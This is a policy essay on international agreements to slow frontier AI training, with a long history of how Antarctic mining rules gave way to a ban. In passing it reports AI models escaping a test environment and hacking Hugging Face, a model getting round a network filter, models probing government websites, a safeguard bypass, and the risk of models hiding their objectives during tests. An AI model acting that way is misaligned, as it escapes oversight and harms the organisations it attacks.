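On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at its launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the software developer Simon Willison recorded a total of 1,324. They included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. The letter warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

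The signatories worried about AI systems that automate AI research while companies are competing hard. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing belief in the industry that progress might soon have to slow but that no company could risk slowing down alone. But the letter did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly supported the request but would have gone somewhat further. The letter's core request names no compute threshold and no condition for using the tools, so both supporters of licensing and people who hope a slowdown will never be needed could sign it.

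Amodei was more specific in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments. Treaty proposals usually work in the opposite order, with states agreeing on rules before outsiders gain access to the companies.

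OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their work. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's pauses after the incident, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's own pauses. The Press Trust of India and the Associated Press reported another pause, which OpenAI announced in September.

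| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments; it also halted external cyber evaluations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, announced by 25 September | Other training and testing of its most capable models, and running them with tools | Until it was confident that it had additional safeguards |

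News agencies gave different reasons for the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, when a model in training got round a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's models had probed US government websites.

The summer pauses show that a company can interrupt valuable training for a few weeks without its competitors doing the same. They are weaker evidence about a pause of years, during which a competitor could catch up. The pauses also covered only part of the companies' work, and OpenAI's came after its models had done something it had not authorised. Each company decided what to stop and when to restart. Evaluators working inside the companies could at least tell outsiders whether those decisions were reasonable.

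Governments also intervened that summer, but they restricted the use of finished models and did not stop anyone from training new ones. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune reported, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do.

### Can states define the trigger in advance?

A pause on agreed conditions requires people to recognise when those conditions have been met, and the available tests cannot reliably show this. As *International Agreements on AI Safety* acknowledges, a small change in the wording of a question can greatly alter a model's score, and nobody can list every dangerous ability beforehand. The UK's AI safety institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe.

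Luca Righetti, whose work the review discusses, also points out that a model may answer hard biology questions well and still be of little use to someone without laboratory skills, although a model that cannot answer them is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon. A treaty that paused training after every high score would therefore stop many harmless models and soon give companies good reasons to ask for exceptions.

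Righetti suggests that governments first ask what result would persuade them and the public that a pause was necessary, then design a test that could produce it. One example is a randomised trial that measures whether a model helps non-experts with a dangerous task. States could agree on the test before they knew whose model would fail it. This approach seems well suited to misuse, where the danger is what people can do with a model's help. It is less convincing for loss of control, because a model that hid its objectives might behave well during the test.

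Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers show that their models are safe, as companies in other high-risk industries must. They accept that developers cannot yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions, and in practice would settle for broader risk assessments. The effect of this requirement depends on what happens when the evidence is unclear, which the Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves open. It says that the institutes should be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but requires a pause only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable. Many models would probably fall between the two. The treaty would come close to a ban if the institutes paused all of these models, and would rarely stop anything if they let them all continue. Negotiators would have to settle this before the wording of individual tests.

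States could also adopt a framework convention, in which they first agree on general duties and create institutions, then negotiate specific limits in later agreements called protocols. Villalobos and Maas recommend this approach for AI and would list the planned protocols at the start, with a timetable for each. This lets states begin before they know where the limits should be, but they might not agree on the limits before a dangerous model appears.

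Plan A relies on openness between the two countries. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the idea as learning what is dangerous and then not doing it. If both countries could study each other's methods, they could change the rules as they learned more, without having to predict every danger in 2029. But they would still need to agree on when models had reached the level of top human experts. A model may be far better than any expert at mathematics and worse than a beginner at something else, and a government that was behind would have a reason to say that models had not yet reached that level.

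Conditional pauses also depend on political will, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* acknowledges that people may act only once AI has caused concrete harm. It recommends requiring companies to report such incidents. A treaty that required a pause after certain incidents would be easier to apply than one based on predictions. But the pause would come only after the first serious incident, which supporters of a ban consider too great a risk.

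### Whether licensing makes large training runs harder to stop

The other main objection is that a licence implies an activity is acceptable as long as the holder follows the rules. Companies invest on that basis, employees and investors come to depend on those companies, and each licence makes the next harder to refuse. Some opponents of mining in Antarctica feared that regulating it would lead to mining, a claim discussed in the section after next.

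Companies in most of the world can already train large models without anyone's permission. A licence would restrict them, and a regulator could refuse to renew it. Even the MIRI draft would license some smaller runs, evidently on the view that licensing one level of activity need not lead to permission for the next. The objection that it would lead there has more force where a licence would allow something that governments would otherwise have prevented.

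Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A would hold back software improvements while letting computing power accumulate. By its estimate, computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, developers would resume the race with about 10,000 times the computing power they had at the start. A training run that needed 100 days on the world's chips in 2030 would take about a day on those of 2033, if a developer could use them all.

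This is why the plan includes destroying new chips. By Forethought's figures, 99% of the world's AI computing power in 2033 would have been built after the deal, so destroying it would return both countries roughly to where they started. But by then their economies would depend on that computing power. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and the rest live largely on a public dividend whose value is tied to computing power. A president who ordered the new data centres destroyed would cut off most of the population's income.

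That dependence might help hold the agreement together, because both governments would have much to lose if it failed. It might also persuade one of them that the other would never carry out its threat. A ban on large training runs would not remove the problem by itself, since companies could keep buying chips to run existing models. States would also have to limit the number of chips and give up some of the growth that Plan A is meant to allow.

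## The case against a treaty on AI training

Some people oppose a treaty because they do not want states to give up the benefits of larger models. Others might accept that loss but think rival states would never agree to stop, or would cheat if they did. Reliable inspections might persuade the second group, but they would mean little to people who want larger models as soon as possible.

### Why rival states might never agree to stop

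Muhammad Amir, an international relations researcher at Deakin University, thinks a pause would require more trust than rival states have in each other. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he argues against the kind of conditional pause described in the last section. He sets aside a permanent freeze on all AI, which he says few credible people support.

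Governments increasingly associate AI with survival, influence and military advantage. A state that paused would immediately lose some of that advantage in exchange for a rival's promise to pause too. Amir doubts that the United States would accept a freeze if it could not verify China's compliance, or that China would stop while American companies were ahead. He thinks a pause would fail as soon as one side suspected the other of cheating.

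He prefers restraints that benefit each state that adopts them, whatever its rivals do. One is a rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force, with enough time and information to decide properly. A military whose systems could escalate a conflict by themselves would endanger itself first. Another is a direct line between major powers, with procedures for when an automated system raises an alert. Countries such as Australia, which will not build the most advanced models, could draft these rules so that neither great power had to propose them to the other.

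These examples do not fully meet his own test. A commander facing faster automated weapons might gain by taking the human out of the decision, especially if, as Amir says, AI shortens crisis decisions from hours to minutes. A direct line is useless unless the other side answers. A limit on training fails the test more clearly, because a state that stopped alone could fall behind. But a restraint that fails the test can still hold. If both states would rather stop together than race, inspections could give each the confidence to stop. If one would prefer to keep training while the other stopped, the agreement would also need penalties.

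Amir thinks nuclear arms control is the right model for an AI treaty's rules but not for enforcing them. Inspectors can examine the centrifuges that enrich uranium, whereas AI depends on data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people spread across the world economy. He points out that within a year of the United States tightening its controls on advanced chips, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing a Huawei phone chip of the kind the controls were meant to block.

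Supporters of a treaty would reply that inspectors would check data centres, which are much easier to find than algorithms, and that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. In the SMIC case, China was responding to restrictions that another country had imposed, and it might behave differently under an agreement it had helped to write. The case is still a warning for any plan that relies on keeping chips from a large country outside the treaty.

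Advocates also argue that states cooperate when it is in their interest, but four agreements they cite as examples did not require any great power to give up something it thought might decide a war. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* cites two agreements from a period of growing rivalry, the UN convention against cybercrime and a treaty on ocean conservation. The campaign group PauseAI cites the whaling ban of 1982 and the ozone agreement of 1987.

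The START nuclear arms treaty of 1991 followed nine years of intermittent negotiation between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the annotated draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Negotiators of an AI treaty would probably have much less time because training runs are growing so quickly.

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests a different way to make promises believable. States would build AI agents that followed instructions unless doing so would breach a specified treaty. If such agents came to do much of the work of AI development, they might refuse to help with a forbidden training run. But the proposal would still require verification, because each state would need to check that its rival's agents really had this restriction.

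### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Amir's most recent evidence is an order that made Anthropic suspend its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity. After the release, Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws.

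On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not call for a general shutdown. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

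The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

The order concerned access to two finished models. Neither Anthropic's statements nor the licence terms that Semafor quoted mention any limit on training. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained an improved classifier (a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests) while the controls were in force. The episode therefore provides little direct evidence on whether a government could stop a large training run.

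Amir uses it to argue that nobody can take knowledge back once it has spread, and Anthropic's tests partly support him. One part of the Amazon report showed how to exploit a software flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including older and weaker ones. But Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting such flaws. The tests showed that rivals shared a minor ability, which is much weaker evidence that they could match the model's most dangerous ones. (Anthropic wanted its models back, so it also had an interest in calling the problem minor.)

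The order also shows how much power a government has over a company on its own territory. Anthropic disputed the decision but complied the same day. Amir's argument is stronger when applied to relations between states. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* suggests that it would make sense for a government to keep models this powerful to itself. If governments think this way, they will be reluctant to let a rival inspect the data centres where companies train these models.

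### Why some people would not want a treaty

The best-known opponents of an AI slowdown in 2026 run companies that stand to lose a great deal from one. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which sells the chips a treaty might restrict, and Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta, which trains its own frontier models. Both spoke out in September after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down together. Neither was responding to a draft treaty, but several of their arguments would apply to one.

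When CBS News asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang whether AI progress should slow and how this would affect American competition with China, he answered, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else." He added that people expected the industry to succeed and contribute to American prosperity, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* in The Free Press Journal. He also told CBS that there was no risk of AI ending the world by 2030, though in August he had said that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). If there were no danger, even a perfectly enforced treaty would have drawbacks and no safety benefit.

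**Lost benefits.** A limit on training would delay whatever larger models might have done for medicine and economic growth. The cost could be very large. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose more capable models would prevent a tenth of those deaths. Each year of delay would then cost 6 million lives. If a pause lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average out of a population of 8 billion. The longest pause worth having would be

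(0.01 × 8 billion) ÷ 6 million per year ≈ 13 years.

If the pause lowered the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the answer would be about 16 months. These inputs are invented, and the calculation leaves out future generations, whose interests would favour a longer pause. It also leaves out economic growth and the disasters AI might help prevent, which would favour a shorter one. But it shows why people who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about a treaty. They may differ on how much a pause would reduce the danger, as well as on how large it is.

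Supporters of a ban reply that people could keep using existing models, and the MIRI draft would let its technical body exempt some larger runs for medicine. They also argue that a ban would only delay most benefits, whereas extinction would be permanent. This is a good reply if the pause gives researchers time to make AI safer. If they learn nothing useful, the pause only postpones the risk, and some people die waiting for better treatments.

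**Concentrated power.** In an August essay challenging companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, Zuckerberg rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe (Griffin and Wagner, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, 2026). In a newspaper article the month before, he had asked whether superintelligence would belong to a few institutions or be open to everyone (Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026).

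The same worry applies to a treaty, because the United States and China would largely set the rules under both the MIRI draft and Plan A. The June order gives some idea of how a government might use such power. Anthropic said the letter ordering the suspension gave no specific details of the security concern. Semafor reported that European officials and other American allies complained about depending on decisions in Washington. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

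Treaty supporters think that uncontrolled development could concentrate power even more, by leaving a superintelligence in the hands of a few people at one company. The technology newsletter Platformer separately objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power and neglects whether anyone can control the systems. Giving everyone access to a model would not help if nobody could control it. Zuckerberg's argument is stronger against a small council with wide powers than against a treaty that left licensing to national regulators, who would at least answer to their own governments.

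Countries that obeyed a treaty might fall behind those that cheated. Courts, journalists and whistleblowers would make a secret project harder to hide in an open society than in a closed one, so a treaty might restrain open societies more. After the June order, critics said the shutdown gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

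But in that case the United States had restricted an American company while Chinese ones carried on, whereas a treaty would be meant to stop both. Supporters would deal with cheating through inspections and control of the chip supply, so this objection depends largely on how well those would work. Huang's answer to CBS suggests that these measures would not change his mind, since he wanted the United States to move quickly whatever other countries did.

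### What opponents would do instead

Zuckerberg would leave decisions about safety to each company. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) describes a post in which he argued that customers would avoid AI agents that did not follow their instructions, and that companies would be liable for any harm their systems caused. He supported using more independent evaluators. He also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same. To reduce the danger further, he suggested that companies use most of their computing power for products rather than for AI that improves itself.

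The Muse example is evidence that a company may accept a delay for safety, but it concerned a model's release, not a limit on training. Market pressure also works best on faults that customers can see, and a model that hid its objectives might sell very well. Liability is also limited, because a company can pay damages only up to what it owns, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe would come too late. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

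Governments could require safety testing through national laws without waiting for a treaty. Anthropic supports a law that would let the US government block unsafe releases through a transparent process. Such laws would be quicker to adopt than an international agreement and easier to correct. But they would not restrain foreign developers, and treaty supporters expect competition to make each government reluctant to adopt stricter rules than the others.

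Another alternative is deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate if a rival tries to gain a decisive advantage through AI. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a version called mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that made an aggressive bid for dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and, if necessary, with physical attacks on its data centres. Each state would hold back for fear of sabotage, so states would not need to trust each other or sign a treaty.

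Deterrence still requires states to detect a dangerous project in time, which is also one of the main difficulties with a treaty. States would have to judge where the limit was, too. Without an agreed threshold, one government might attack a data centre that another considered ordinary, which could start a war. Supporters of a treaty can therefore argue that written limits and inspections would make deterrence safer. The MIRI draft combines a treaty with deterrence, as it would allow attacks on a forbidden project as a last resort.

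A War on the Rocks (2026) analysis argues that AI is a poor subject for arms control because it has so many civilian uses, cheating is hard to detect, and states do not want to reveal what they can do. Great powers are also reluctant to restrict a technology whose military value is still so uncertain. The analysis, published in the defence and foreign policy magazine, recommends judging the new American and Chinese plans for a dialogue and an AI incident channel by the more modest standard of confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other's actions, without limiting what either side can build.

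Several examples date from the Cold War. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, which Washington used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misunderstandings. The two countries signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972 and created centres for reducing nuclear risk in 1987. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents, and in 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the US election.

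States can easily abandon these arrangements. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one of them, the Vienna Document. Treaty supporters also object that a hotline would not stop a company from training a dangerous model, and the analysis in War on the Rocks says that the new measures would not restrain AI development. Still, in the gradual route that MIRI describes, states tell each other about major training runs before negotiating limits, so a measure that opponents prefer to a treaty could also be a step towards one.

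### The questions on which the views part

- **Can states agree on rules in advance?** Licensing large training runs depends on finishing the rules before the danger arrives.
- **Do temporary bans last?** A pause may end too soon, or continue long after the reason for it has gone.
- **Is the comparison with shared resources sound?** States may find it easier to leave minerals or fish alone than to give up a technology with military uses.
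- **Can anyone check compliance?** Amir's argument from trust is much weaker if inspectors can reliably detect a forbidden run.
- **Does a limit keep its effect?** Better algorithms could let developers build dangerous models without exceeding it.
- **Would rivals join?** A treaty without either the United States or China would leave a leading developer free to continue.

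## How mining rules for Antarctica were replaced by a mining ban

Supporters of licensing assume that states can agree on rules before an activity grows too large to control, and governments did so for mining in Antarctica. They spent six years negotiating a detailed permit system, although no Antarctic mining industry existed. They finished it in 1988 but then abandoned it, and by October 1991 they had adopted a ban instead.

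### Claims on hold and stations open to inspection

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Some of the claims overlap. Other countries recognise none of the claims, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023), while the United States and Russia have made no claim but maintain a "basis of claim", meaning they reserve the right to make one.

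These seven states and five others, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. It entered into force in June 1961. Article IV, as printed in the UK Foreign Office's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), freezes the dispute over territory. A state keeps its claim when it joins, but other members need not recognise the claim. Nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force, such as building a station or drilling a well, can support or weaken a claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

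The treaty also bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. To check compliance, Article VII allows each state with a vote to appoint observers, who can go anywhere in Antarctica at any time. They can inspect any station or equipment, as well as ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading there. States must announce their expeditions in advance. Governments could probably accept such open inspection because they had already agreed to keep military activity off the continent, so they had few secrets there to protect.

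The states with a vote, called Consultative Parties, are the original twelve and any later members that carry out substantial research in Antarctica. A measure takes effect only when all of them approve it.

The Antarctic Treaty contains no rules on minerals. Its negotiators considered the subject in 1959 but decided it was too early to address, according to the introductory note in *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*.

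### A voluntary halt while governments wrote the rules

In 1970, companies that search for oil and minerals began asking whether they could prospect in the seas around Antarctica, and the Consultative Parties discussed mining for the first time. At their 1975 meeting, whose report appears in *Antarctic Treaty*, the Parties urged states and private individuals not to explore for minerals or extract them commercially.

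They strengthened this appeal in 1977 with Recommendation IX-1 (English text in Tractatenblad, *Verdrag inzake Antarctica*, 1978). Governments were to urge their citizens and other states to "refrain from all exploration and exploitation of Antarctic mineral resources" while the governments made progress towards agreed rules. The moratorium had no end date. Its wording was weak, because governments promised only to urge restraint and set no penalty for ignoring them. It also did not settle what would happen if the talks stopped making progress.

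Nobody mined in Antarctica during the talks, but the moratorium never had to stop a company that was ready to start. Nobody had found a deposit worth the cost of extracting from beneath thick ice or a stormy, freezing sea.

The governments saw the halt as a way to gain time to write rules, and the scientists they consulted did not tell them to forbid mining. A group from the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research concluded, in effect, that the risks were great but did not rule out mining from the start. Another group of experts reported in 1977 that there were "no effective methods for the full restoration" of sites disturbed by mining, so governments already knew they could not fully repair the damage when they began writing the rules. A later resolution by the International Union for Conservation of Nature, *The Antarctic Minerals Activity*, quoted this finding.

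Governments did not agree to begin formal negotiations until 1981, mainly because of disputes over territory. Issuing a mining permit implies authority over the land, and the 1959 Antarctic Treaty had not settled who held that authority. According to the introductory note, governments agreed to negotiate only after they had settled a paragraph on the position of states with territorial claims. They concluded the convention in Wellington on 2 June 1988, eighteen years after the companies' first inquiries.

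### How the 1988 convention would have worked

The *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (CRAMRA, 1988) divided mining into three stages. The first, prospecting, required no permit. A company could survey the rock, take small samples and drill up to 25 metres deep if a government sponsored it and notified the other members at least nine months in advance. Prospecting gave the company no right to what it found, but the company could keep commercially valuable data secret for ten years, or longer if the sponsoring government certified that the data still had commercial value.

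Exploration, which included deep drilling, was much harder to begin. A government first had to ask a new Antarctic Mineral Resources Commission to open an area for a particular mineral. Scientific advisers would assess the request, and all the member states would discuss it at a meeting. The Commission could open the area only by consensus, so any of its members could keep it closed.

After opening an area, the Commission would set up a Regulatory Committee for it, normally made up of four states with claims in Antarctica and six without. The committee would divide the area into blocks, consider applications and write the detailed terms for each project. To approve those terms and issue an exploration permit, it needed two-thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group. If all ten members voted, at least three claimants and four of the other states had to agree, so two claimants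 could block a mine but a single state no longer could. The Commission could ask the committee to reconsider but could not overrule it.

The third stage, commercial extraction, required a second permit, but the exploration permit already gave the company exclusive rights to the minerals in its block. The committee would check whether the company had changed its plans or new information showed unexpected damage. If the committee saw no need to change the terms, it had to issue the permit "without delay". The main political decision therefore came before anyone had drilled deeply enough to know what minerals were there.

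The environmental tests applied throughout. No activity could go ahead until there was enough information to judge its effects and the responsible body had concluded that it would not significantly harm air, water, wildlife or the climate. Safe technology had to exist, along with the means to monitor the site and respond to accidents. The body also had to consider the combined effect of all activities in Antarctica. As written, these tests were close to the proof of safety that Miotti and Wasil want from AI developers. But the convention did not define "significant", and much would have depended on how strictly members interpreted it.

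A company would also have had to pay for environmental damage even if it had not been careless, except in cases of extraordinary natural disaster, war or terrorism. If its government's failure to supervise it properly had led to the damage, that government would have owed whatever the company did not pay. The members had to agree on the details in a separate protocol, which needed consensus in the Commission and then the same difficult ratification as the convention. No government could apply for an exploration permit until that protocol bound it. Even if CRAMRA had entered into force at once, drilling might have been many years away.

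### Why every claimant had to ratify

The convention gave claimant states privileges to make it acceptable to them. A state that claimed an area opened to mining would automatically sit on that area's Regulatory Committee, could nominate the other claimants on the committee, and would help draft the terms for each mine. The claimant did not have to admit that the land belonged to anyone else. States that recognised no claims could take the view that an international committee, not the claimant, was issuing the permit. The convention left open who would receive any royalties.

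Because of these privileges, any one of nine states could apparently stop the convention from taking effect. Article 62 required ratification by 16 of the Consultative Parties that had attended the final negotiating session, including every state needed to set up the convention's institutions "in respect of every area of Antarctica". A committee for the Australian sector could not exist without Australia, and the same was true of the other six claimants and their sectors. The United States and the Soviet Union were entitled to seats on every committee, so the convention appears to have needed their ratification too.

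The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the same weakness, but in Antarctica it arose because nobody had settled who owned the land.

### Why Australia and France turned against the convention

Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced on 22 May 1989 that his government opposed mining in Antarctica and would not sign the convention. Michel Rocard, the French prime minister, joined him that August. According to the Australian Antarctic Program, the two leaders argued that mining was incompatible with protecting Antarctica's fragile environment, which scientists also needed for monitoring global changes. They proposed a full environmental agreement that would ban mining. Because both countries claimed territory in Antarctica, their refusal was enough to keep the convention from taking effect, and no state ever ratified it.

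Some environmental campaigners had gone further and argued that regulating mining would encourage it. Parts of the convention's text support this argument. Before the convention, a company that found oil could not be sure which government, if any, could give it a secure right to extract the oil. The convention would have provided an exclusive right that all its members accepted, making it easier to raise money for a mine. Companies could also have spent years prospecting without a permit, and their governments would then have had a reason to press for the area to be opened. The nearly automatic second permit would have made it hard to stop a project after that.

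But any member of the Commission could have refused to open an area, and companies had shown interest in 1970, when there were no rules. The argument also depends on what would have replaced the convention. CRAMRA would almost certainly have made mining more likely than a binding ban would, but it might have made mining less likely than a voluntary halt that depended on continued progress towards rules, and it would at least have made mining safer. Hawke's case was strong because he thought a ban was achievable. If he had been wrong, Australia would have helped destroy the only detailed protection that governments had agreed on.

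Two accidents made that case more persuasive. In January 1989 the Argentine ship *Bahía Paraíso* ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked diesel fuel. Two months later the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled a huge amount of crude oil in Alaska, where the cold and remoteness hampered the clean-up. Neither ship was involved in Antarctic mining, but both accidents showed how serious a spill could be in a cold, remote place. Hawke made his announcement only two months after the Alaskan spill.

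Maritime Professional reports that the refusal to ratify followed years of campaigning by the environmental groups in the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, which wanted to make the continent a "World Park". Jacques Cousteau, the ocean explorer and film-maker, took up the cause in France. Governments still finished the convention in 1988, so the campaigns alone cannot explain why two of those governments changed their minds a year later. But because of the campaigns, politicians had a well-developed alternative available when they wanted one.

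Domestic politics probably helped too. Hawke's Labor Party faced an election in 1990 and wanted environmentalists' votes. Australia also claims more of Antarctica than any other country, and some Australians disliked the idea of an international committee licensing mines on land they regarded as Australian. A ban prevented this without requiring Australia to give up its claim.

The change was easier because little money was at stake. The convention mentions only "the possibility that exploitable mineral resources may exist", no company was operating a mine, and no town depended on one. The lack of an industry helps explain why Australia could refuse the convention at little economic cost and why other governments followed within two and a half years, and it is the best explanation for why the change succeeded. It does not explain why the change came in 1989, because there had been no industry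 in 1988 either. The accidents and the coming election seem the best explanation for the timing.

### From rejected rules to a ban

The Consultative Parties met in Paris in October 1989 and agreed to discuss environmental protection at a special meeting the following year. The talks opened in Viña del Mar, Chile, in November 1990 and continued in Madrid. Governments adopted *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, also called the Madrid Protocol, on 4 October 1991.

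The negotiators could work so quickly partly because a ban meant they no longer had to decide who would issue permits or which states would sit on each committee. They could also reuse some of the standards developed over six years of negotiating CRAMRA. Article 3 of *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* repeats much of CRAMRA's list of environmental tests, often in nearly the same words, and applies it to research stations and tourism.

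Ratification was slower because all 26 states that were Consultative Parties when the Protocol was adopted had to ratify it before it could take effect, and many had to pass new laws first. It entered into force on 14 January 1998, more than six years after its adoption. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* calls the change from regulation to a ban rapid, which describes the political decision better than the legal process.

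### What Articles 7 and 25 require

Article 7 is a single sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The ban covers exploration and extraction, and also prospecting, which CRAMRA would have allowed without a permit. The Protocol does not allow reservations.

The mining ban has no expiry date, although people often say it ends in 2048. From that year, 50 years after the Protocol entered into force, Article 25 lets any Consultative Party request a review conference, which gives states a second way to change the Protocol. A review is not automatic, and even if a conference takes place, the ban continues unless the states agree to change it.

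| Way to change the ban | When it is available | Votes needed to adopt the change | Ratifications needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | At any time | All Consultative Parties | All Consultative Parties |
| Review conference | At a Consultative Party's request, from January 2048 | A majority of all parties, including three-quarters of the 26 Consultative Parties of 1991 | Three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties, including all 26 of those from 1991 |

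The review conference makes it easier to adopt a change but hardly easier to bring one into force. Up to six of the 26 states could oppose lifting the ban and be outvoted, but any one of them could then block the change by declining to ratify it.

Article 25(5) also keeps the ban in place until a binding legal system for mining is in force. That system must include an agreed method of deciding whether any mining is acceptable and on what terms, and must protect the interests of states on both sides of the dispute over territory. To lift the ban, a conference would therefore have to adopt a replacement for CRAMRA at the same time, and governments took until 1988 to agree on CRAMRA itself. Plan A also has a relaxation condition, but that one depends on science instead of diplomacy.

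States also have a narrow way to leave the Protocol. If a review conference votes to replace the ban with mining rules, but the change has not entered into force three years later because some governments have not ratified it, any party may give notice that it is withdrawing. The withdrawal takes effect two years after that notice. Even if a conference met and voted in 2048, the first state could not leave by this route until 2053. A state that wanted to mine could not use the clause on its own, because it would first need enough votes at the conference. The clause mainly protects a large majority from a few states that refuse to ratify, and the threat of others leaving would put pressure on those few.

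The 1959 treaty has a similar clause, which has allowed any Consultative Party to request a review conference since 1991, but none has. This suggests that a review date can pass without a crisis, although the 1959 treaty does not ban mining.

### Russian surveys and the position in 2026

The ban's exception for research is hard to police. A survey ship that sends sound waves into the seabed does much the same thing whether its owner wants to understand the continent's history or find oil. The introductory note to CRAMRA acknowledged that some geological research uses methods "virtually indistinguishable" from prospecting. It said research differed in that governments had to announce it beforehand and make the results freely available.

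Rosgeologia, a Russian state company, has carried out seismic surveys in Antarctic waters, and in 2020 it publicly described one of them as a way to assess the area's oil and gas prospects. Russia maintains that the work is scientific research and complies with the ban. Other governments can ask to see the data, and under the Protocol they could take a dispute about the ban (Article 7) to arbitration if a year of consultation failed. No state is publicly known to have done so. The surveys have not led to drilling, so they are stronger evidence that Russia may be preparing for a time after the ban than that it has already broken it.

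Governments have repeatedly reaffirmed the mining ban. In 2016 all 29 Consultative Parties resolved to "retain and continue to implement" it, partly in response to media reports that it would expire in 2048, according to Offshore Energy's *Antarctic Treaty Parties Stand Firm behind Antarctic Mining Ban*. They did so again in the 2023 Helsinki Declaration, which also warned against the myth about 2048. Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* points out that the declaration is not binding and that the ban could still come under pressure once states can request a review. China joined the declaration along with countries such as Australia and France, but governments give up very little by making such a statement 25 years before a possible review.

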